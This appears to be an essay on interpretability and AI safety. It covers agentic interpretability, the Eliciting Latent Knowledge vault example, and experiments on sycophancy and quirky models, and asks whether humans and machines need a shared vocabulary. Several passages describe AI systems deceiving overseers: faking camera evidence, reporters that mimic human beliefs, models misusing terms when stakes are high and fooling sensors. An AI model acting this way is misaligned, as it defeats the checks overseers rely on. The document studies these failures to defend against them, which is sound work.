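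A result can also remain only partly understood for some time. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way of describing its points with complex numbers. The accompanying paper, written using Claude, was nearly 100 pages long. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that a mathematician at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. But the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid said the effort to understand Alpöge's proof and connect it with the formal one had "just begun". Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a clearer account of the argument.

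Being able to improve a result is a good sign that people have understood it. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly any faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε was around 10⁻³⁸. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Will Sawin soon modified the construction and raised the exponent to about 1.014. Sawin could hardly have done this without understanding much of how the construction worked.

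These examples concern famous problems, which attract experts. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and when Aaronson wrote about it the next day, people had understood hardly any of the proofs. He contrasts this with Anthropic's handling of a new algorithm for another old problem. Anthropic paid two computer scientists to write up its model's idea, so the public received a version that people had already understood. This saves readers work, but it also lets the company choose who explains the result.

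Studying a proof also teaches people about mathematics rather than about the model that produced it. Tao's account explains why the counterexample works, but not how Fable found it.

### Asking the model to teach

Tao and Moshkovitz both used AI models for help with the mathematics. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt, Nanda, Fiedel and Tafjord (2025) propose using conversations with models to understand the models themselves. They call this agentic interpretability, and contrast it with inspective interpretability, in which researchers examine the internals of a passive model. Probes, sparse autoencoders and reverse engineering are inspective methods.

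On their definition, an agentic method actively helps a person understand over several turns of conversation. The model builds and uses a mental model of the person, who in turn forms a better mental model of the machine. This has three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question.
- **Multi-turn interaction.** The person can ask follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings as they arise.
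- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and gets wrong, while the person learns how the model works. The model's record can be as simple as remembering that someone has never studied gravitational waves.

Without a record of the user, a model would have to guess what needs explaining or explain everything at length. An ordinary chatbot that answers one question at a time wouldn't meet the definition, even if its answers were good.

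The paper's main example is an imaginary chess tutor that combines AlphaZero's skill with a language model's ability to talk. Suppose a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. The tutor would detect this and introduce a new word, "super_chess_37", for a superhuman concept just beyond the player's reach. It would design puzzles about the concept, explain it in small steps and answer questions. The paper's other examples are also imaginary.

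New words are more clearly useful in tutoring than in watching or studying, because teacher and student have to keep returning to the same unfamiliar idea. A player could ask whether super_chess_37 still applies if a pawn moves, or ask for a similar-looking position that lacks it. The tutor might manage with a temporary phrase such as "the idea from the last puzzle", but a fixed word becomes more useful when several people want to compare what they learned or when the lessons last for months.

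The tutor's explanation of its own word also has to be accurate. *AI Finds A Way* notes that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English. But Press and Golubev found that a strong language model rarely gave a chess explanation that held up in new positions unless it could choose from ideas that a program had already tested. A fluent tutor could therefore teach a player a false account of super_chess_37, and the player might still do better at the puzzles.

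Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest checking a model's account by altering its internals during the conversation. They call this "open-model surgery" and compare it to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers might disable some connections or strengthen an activation, then ask the model to explain what changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can see.

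This is a promising way to test explanations, but a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model was lying. In Lindsey's experiments, the best models noticed and named an inserted concept in only about a fifth of trials. An honest model could easily fail to explain a change to its own activations, and the change could also damage its ability to answer. Researchers would first need to know how well honest models do on such tests.

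Even without deception, the conversations would be hard to evaluate. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe the human as "entangled" in the loop, because each reply changes what the model says next. Researchers can rerun a probe on the same activations, but a person who repeats a lesson will remember it from the first time. Using language models in place of people would make experiments cheaper, but a simulated student may not be confused by the same things as a real one. Measuring a practical result, such as how quickly developers fix a fault, avoids some of these problems.

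People may also prefer different explanations, even when they are colleagues with the same training, and a small change in wording can lead a model to a different answer. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the resulting interpretation depends on how the conversation went, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose ending each conversation with a written report that others can check. People could then discuss the report, but two users could still end up with different reports about the same model.

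The conversations would also be incomplete, because a model that teaches what a user wants to know may never mention a rare behaviour that nobody asks about. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work, such as looking for hidden goals. They expect agentic methods to be most useful while models are largely cooperative. A model that has detailed information about a user, including what confuses them, could also deceive them more easily, because it could predict which false explanation they are likely to accept.

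The user studies of 2026 test only parts of the proposal. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rule-based dialogue in an existing explanation system with a language model that calls the same explanation tools. In a study with 30 people, users completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns. This is evidence that flexible conversation helps, but the language model was explaining a separate predictive model, not itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that the language model's answers matched the tools' output more than 90% of the time, but they did not check whether the tools had explained the predictive model correctly.

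*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a larger study, with 131 people, of a language model's explanations about possible plans. There too, people were learning about a task, not the model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) is more relevant because its interface shows people a language model's activations as they chat. This improved their sense of how the model's behaviour drifts over a conversation. But people learned from the interface, and the model didn't adapt its explanations to what each user knew. Agentic interpretability is so far a proposal that hasn't been tested directly. A direct test would compare a tutor that keeps track of what the learner knows with one that doesn't, then ask the learners to predict the model's behaviour in new cases.

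## Whether AI safety requires a shared human-machine vocabulary

Kim expects conversation with machines to help with AI safety as well as chess teaching. In *Model Interpretability & Editing*, her 2023 lecture at Stanford University, she compared an AI system to an unusual colleague who is very good at something but may have different values and may not care about surviving. She said people would have to get to know such a colleague through conversation, and called solving this problem "a superset of solving AI safety".

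The argument behind the remark seems to run like this:

1. An AI system may have different values from people and may think in concepts they lack.
2. To use it safely, people must be able to find out what it is going to do and tell it what they want.
3. Both require a meaningful conversation, which requires a shared vocabulary.
4. So anyone who could hold such conversations would have what safety requires, and could learn new things from the machine as well.

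If one problem is a superset of another, solving the larger one also solves the smaller one. Taken literally, Kim's remark means that good communication would be sufficient for safety. It doesn't rule out making AI safe in some other way. Step 3 does imply that a shared vocabulary is necessary, which could be true even if it weren't sufficient. About a minute later, Kim made a weaker claim, that learning new concepts and vocabulary will help people build machines that fit their values better. A shared vocabulary could help in this way without being necessary or sufficient.

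### Goals and plans in the wrong terms

The best argument that AI safety requires a shared vocabulary starts with the instructions people give. Suppose a city asks an AI system to keep its river clean, and the system takes "clean" to mean good readings at six monitoring stations. The system could succeed by its own concept if it sent the pollution where there is no station. Repeating the instruction wouldn't help unless the city first conveyed its own concept of a clean river to the system.

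The same difficulty arises when people approve a plan. If the system proposes new drainage works and promises a clean river, officials who sign the plan are agreeing to something other than what they think. Safeguards that rely on a person stating a goal or checking a proposal seem to need words that mean much the same to the person and the system. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat understanding and control as parts of one communication problem.

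### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more precise version of this worry. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plans whose videos look good to them. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

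A plan could make the diamond look safe on video by putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the trick somehow, so in a sense it knows that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such knowledge when people ask. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

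People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and answers from that. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
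|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores. Their answers differ only in the case of the skilled thief, which is when people most need the truth. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because its answers match the mistaken labels.

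Translation may also be difficult because the predictor may have nothing like a concept of a diamond's location. It might instead record what is at each point in space, so the reporter would have to search those points and decide whether the diamond's position counts as "inside the vault". Christiano and colleagues call this kind of difference an ontology mismatch. They worry most about cases in which the machine's way of representing the world is neither more nor less detailed than ours and may not look like a set of concepts at all.

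### Trying to rule out the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a possible world where it would fail.

One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning doesn't. With a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the human simulator.

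They also consider rewarding reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculation. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait to learn whether anything reveals the theft, so the reward seems to favour the translator.

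The other player then imagines a more careful thief, who first makes sure that nobody could notice a theft and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor therefore computes what people will believe before it computes what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that says "yes" at the first sign of either would be faster than an honest one, but it would be wrong about this thief.

Every method they tried failed against at least one such attack. They were still fairly hopeful, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

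### What ELK asks of a vocabulary

In ELK's vault example, people already know what diamonds, cameras and thefts are, but they lack a reliable connection between those words and what the predictor represents. This makes ELK a weaker argument for building a shared vocabulary than it first appears.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that already make sense to people and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. They leave out explaining new concepts to people, and think there is a good chance that safety doesn't require it.

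In one of their examples, an AI system describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a lasting object. Someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nothing has happened to the chair, the system should say yes, because to a person that is why the chair looks the same. If somebody has secretly swapped it for a copy, the system must not give that explanation. It doesn't have to explain how the swap worked, and it could even say that the chair looks the same for reasons beyond the person's understanding. That answer would be enough to make people suspicious, even if the full explanation involved concepts in M−H.

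They think this could be enough because an AI system could keep people safe and leave the hard questions about what people want to their wiser future selves. As long as things are going well, it will be obvious whether people are alive and healthy.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a weakness in the plan at length. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads you, five years later, to devote your life to making paperclips. Every day in between looks normal, so narrow questions won't expose the manipulation. A more ambitious reporter could warn you that the advertisement will change your values in a way you wouldn't approve of, but explaining how might require concepts you don't have.

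They hope to do without such a warning by comparing many possible futures that look equally good to you today. In nearly all of them you see a different advertisement and never come to value paperclips, so the system should give little weight to the one in which you do. But this requires the system to report what would have happened otherwise, and they aren't sure it could.

The comparison can also give the wrong answer. If most possible changes to the air slowly drove people mad, a system that went by the majority of futures would choose one in which people go mad. It would need another rule, such as keeping people in conditions similar to those they are used to.

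ELK supports the view that a model's knowledge must connect to human concepts. It gives less support to the claim that people must learn the machine's concepts, except perhaps to guard against manipulation they couldn't otherwise recognise.

### Progress since 2021

Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, but nobody has solved the problem in general. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic still listed it as an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike failures that have public benchmarks.

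Researchers have made more progress with test cases they can check. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still read the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. This is evidence that a model's internal knowledge can survive training to say something else. But the researchers already knew the right answers, so they could tell when a probe had found the truth, which nobody could do in the vault example.

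External auditors often can't use a probe. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that they generally have no access to a model's activations before its release and can only send it prompts. They could use a new word in a prompt, though the developer would have to add it to the model first.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more honest by telling them how flawed their feedback was. In one experiment, a small model had to judge a user's answer to a sum. If the user said that 3 + 4 = 8, the model earned 1 point for calling this wrong and s points for agreeing. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing sometimes earned more points than correcting the user. Each prompt included a label showing how easily flattery would sway the evaluator. After training, the researchers set this label to 0%,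 which described a stricter evaluator than any the model had seen.

The model then accepted wrong answers 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% after training without labels. The results varied widely, and in three of nine runs the model remained as sycophantic as before. Training had also rewarded truthful answers more whenever s was below 1, so the model didn't have to generalise very far. In a second experiment, on political writing, the labels raised even-handedness from 50% to 65%, but the model had scored 82% before the researchers trained it on biased articles.

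The method uses plain English and works only if the model understands a description of an ideal evaluator roughly as people do, so it is a small example of shared concepts helping with safety. It doesn't test the hard part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which involves answers people can't check, because people can easily check one-digit sums.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself moved towards studying mechanisms. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the aim as distinguishing predictions where the diamond really stays in the vault from those where somebody tampers with the cameras. As the title suggests, a system might do this by noticing when a familiar-looking result has an unusual internal cause. This could work without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. ARC now describes its research as a search for formal explanations of how neural networks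 produce their behaviour. In *returning to arc*, its executive director says the next step is to use such explanations to detect and correct misalignment, and calls this an ambitious bet.

### Shared words and honest answers

A theorem from 2026 bears directly on whether a shared vocabulary would be sufficient. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the AI system itself considers most probable. If the question is about Y and the system has observed o, then answering y is honest when

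P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′

The probabilities come from the system's own model of the world. Suppose it has followed the thief's movements and gives a 90% chance that the diamond is gone. Its honest answer is then "gone", even if that is false. A person who sees only the video might put the chance of theft at 2%, so a system that matches the person's judgement would say the diamond is still there.

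Friedl and colleagues prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible in training. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system will copy their judgement. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that copies them. The second result applies to any method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. It doesn't establish how likely copying is, and it doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internals to choose between honest systems and imitators.

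The proof assumes that people and the system share a language in which each question means the same thing to both. Even then, feedback on the system's answers can't guarantee honesty. This is strong evidence against reading Kim's remark as a claim about vocabulary alone. A con artist shares a language with the victim and uses it to make the fraud more convincing. An uncooperative model could use a new word correctly in every test, then misuse it once when the stakes were high.

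Kim could answer that a conversation is only meaningful if both sides are honest. Solving communication would then solve more of AI safety, but most of the difficulty would be in making the system honest, and new words don't do that. Even an honest system might have harmful goals and describe them openly, and people would still need to be able to stop it.

Friedl and colleagues also admit that their definition fails when a question is about something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world. It is unclear what an honest answer would be in that case. Asking a system what it knows therefore seems to require some shared concepts, though these can't ensure a truthful reply.

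### Control without understanding

Hewitt and colleagues describe understanding and control as often being two sides of the same coin. But Kim's lecture includes an example from her own research in which controlling a model did not require understanding its concepts first.

She and her colleagues examined ROME, a method for changing single facts in a language model. ROME relies on causal tracing. Researchers run a model on a phrase such as "The Space Needle is located in", then run it again with noise added to "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" a less likely answer. They then restore the activations from the first run, one place at a time, to see which ones bring "Seattle" back. The place where this works best seems the natural place to edit the fact.

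But a layer's tracing results had almost no relation to how well an edit to that layer worked. In the slides for *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (2023), Kim attributes 94% of the variation in success to the choice of layer and advises researchers to pick a good layer without worrying about where the fact is. The result comes from one model and one set of facts, and changing a fact is much simpler than conveying a value. Still, it shows that people can sometimes change a model's output without knowing how the model stores the relevant knowledge.

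Whether control over machines makes them safer also depends on who has it. Hewitt and colleagues concede in their impact statement that people can use better control for harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. They compare a shared vocabulary to the common language that lets a new employee support a team, but that language would be just as useful if the team were committing fraud.

New words are easy to use in a prompt, which also makes them easier to misuse. Africa and Holmes deleted their word for harmful behaviour so that users couldn't bring the behaviour back. That precaution works if the developer keeps the model's weights private. It also leaves the developer to decide which words exist, and a developer could train one that made a model more manipulative towards its users. If the model is open, anyone can train a new word and share its few thousand numbers.

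### Gradual disempowerment

Kim, Hewitt and their colleagues suggest another reason to teach people about machines. Agentic interpretability, in which a model helps its user to understand it, could reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people slowly lose influence over their economies and governments by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, even if no system seizes power. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* values human understanding for its own sake and warns that people may fall behind rapidly improving models. It argues that the danger is greatest for people without technical training, since opaque technologies have often deepened social divisions.

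One objection is that people could understand the process and still be unable to stop it. A shop owner whose competitors all let AI systems choose their stock and set their prices may know exactly where this leads, but could go out of business by refusing to do the same. The problem is the owner's incentives, which no explanation from the model would change.

Despite the objection, a weaker version of the claim still holds. Better communication would slow the loss of influence, because part of the pressure to hand over decisions comes from the time it takes to check them. If the owner needs a day to follow the system's reasoning, checking is hard to justify, but if ten minutes is enough, the owner can stay involved for longer. Competition could still make even ten minutes too long.

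### Four tasks

A shared vocabulary matters most when people are specifying values. The city can't get a clean river from a system that represents only sensor readings, so the system needs something close to the human concept of a clean river. Such concepts are either in H−M, meaning humans have them and the machine doesn't, or in the overlap but poorly matched. People then have to teach them to the machine through new words, examples or ordinary training.

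Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to rely on fewer shared concepts. People would judge only what happens to them over the next day, for instance whether they were fed and came to no harm. They would then choose which possible future version of themselves to trust with the next decision, and that version would choose in turn. Nobody would have to define a good future in advance. The system would still have to share the concepts of food, harm and being the same person, and apply them correctly in situations where people couldn't check.

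Judging a superhuman plan also requires some shared concepts, but often only those needed to describe the outcome. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People don't need to understand the production process, but they do need to know if the factory is secretly making tiny drones that will kill everyone, and existing words are enough to tell them that.

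New concepts matter more when people can't evaluate the outcome. Christiano and colleagues give the example of whether an alien form of life has moral value, a question that might require ideas nobody has yet. They would leave such questions to people in the future. That is sensible if the decision can wait, but someone asked to approve an irreversible plan today would need to learn the new ideas first or refuse the plan. New words would also help in less extreme cases by letting people discuss why one plan is better than another without repeating long descriptions.

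A shared vocabulary may help people catch deception, but it isn't required, since a detector needs only a reliable signal. Once people have found a lie, ordinary words are usually enough to describe it. Shared concepts become more useful when investigators want to know why a model misled them, but they shouldn't rely on the model's own definitions, because a deceptive model has a reason to define things misleadingly.

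Limiting damage depends least on what the AI system understands. A bank can cap how much money a system may transfer in a day without knowing whether it shares the bank's concept of money. An administrator can cut off a system's internet access or shut the system down, whatever its concept of the internet. Such limits also apply to an uncooperative system, as long as it can't get around them.

Limits on a system's actions work best when people can state them in terms that a computer can check, such as a sum of money or a list of files. A rule against "serious harm" requires someone or something to decide what counts, which brings back the problem of specifying values. A capable system might also find ways around a limit that nobody anticipated. Christiano and colleagues similarly think it is sensible to add more cameras to the vault in their example, but they would rather not depend on people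 being able to add sensors faster than the system learns to fool them.
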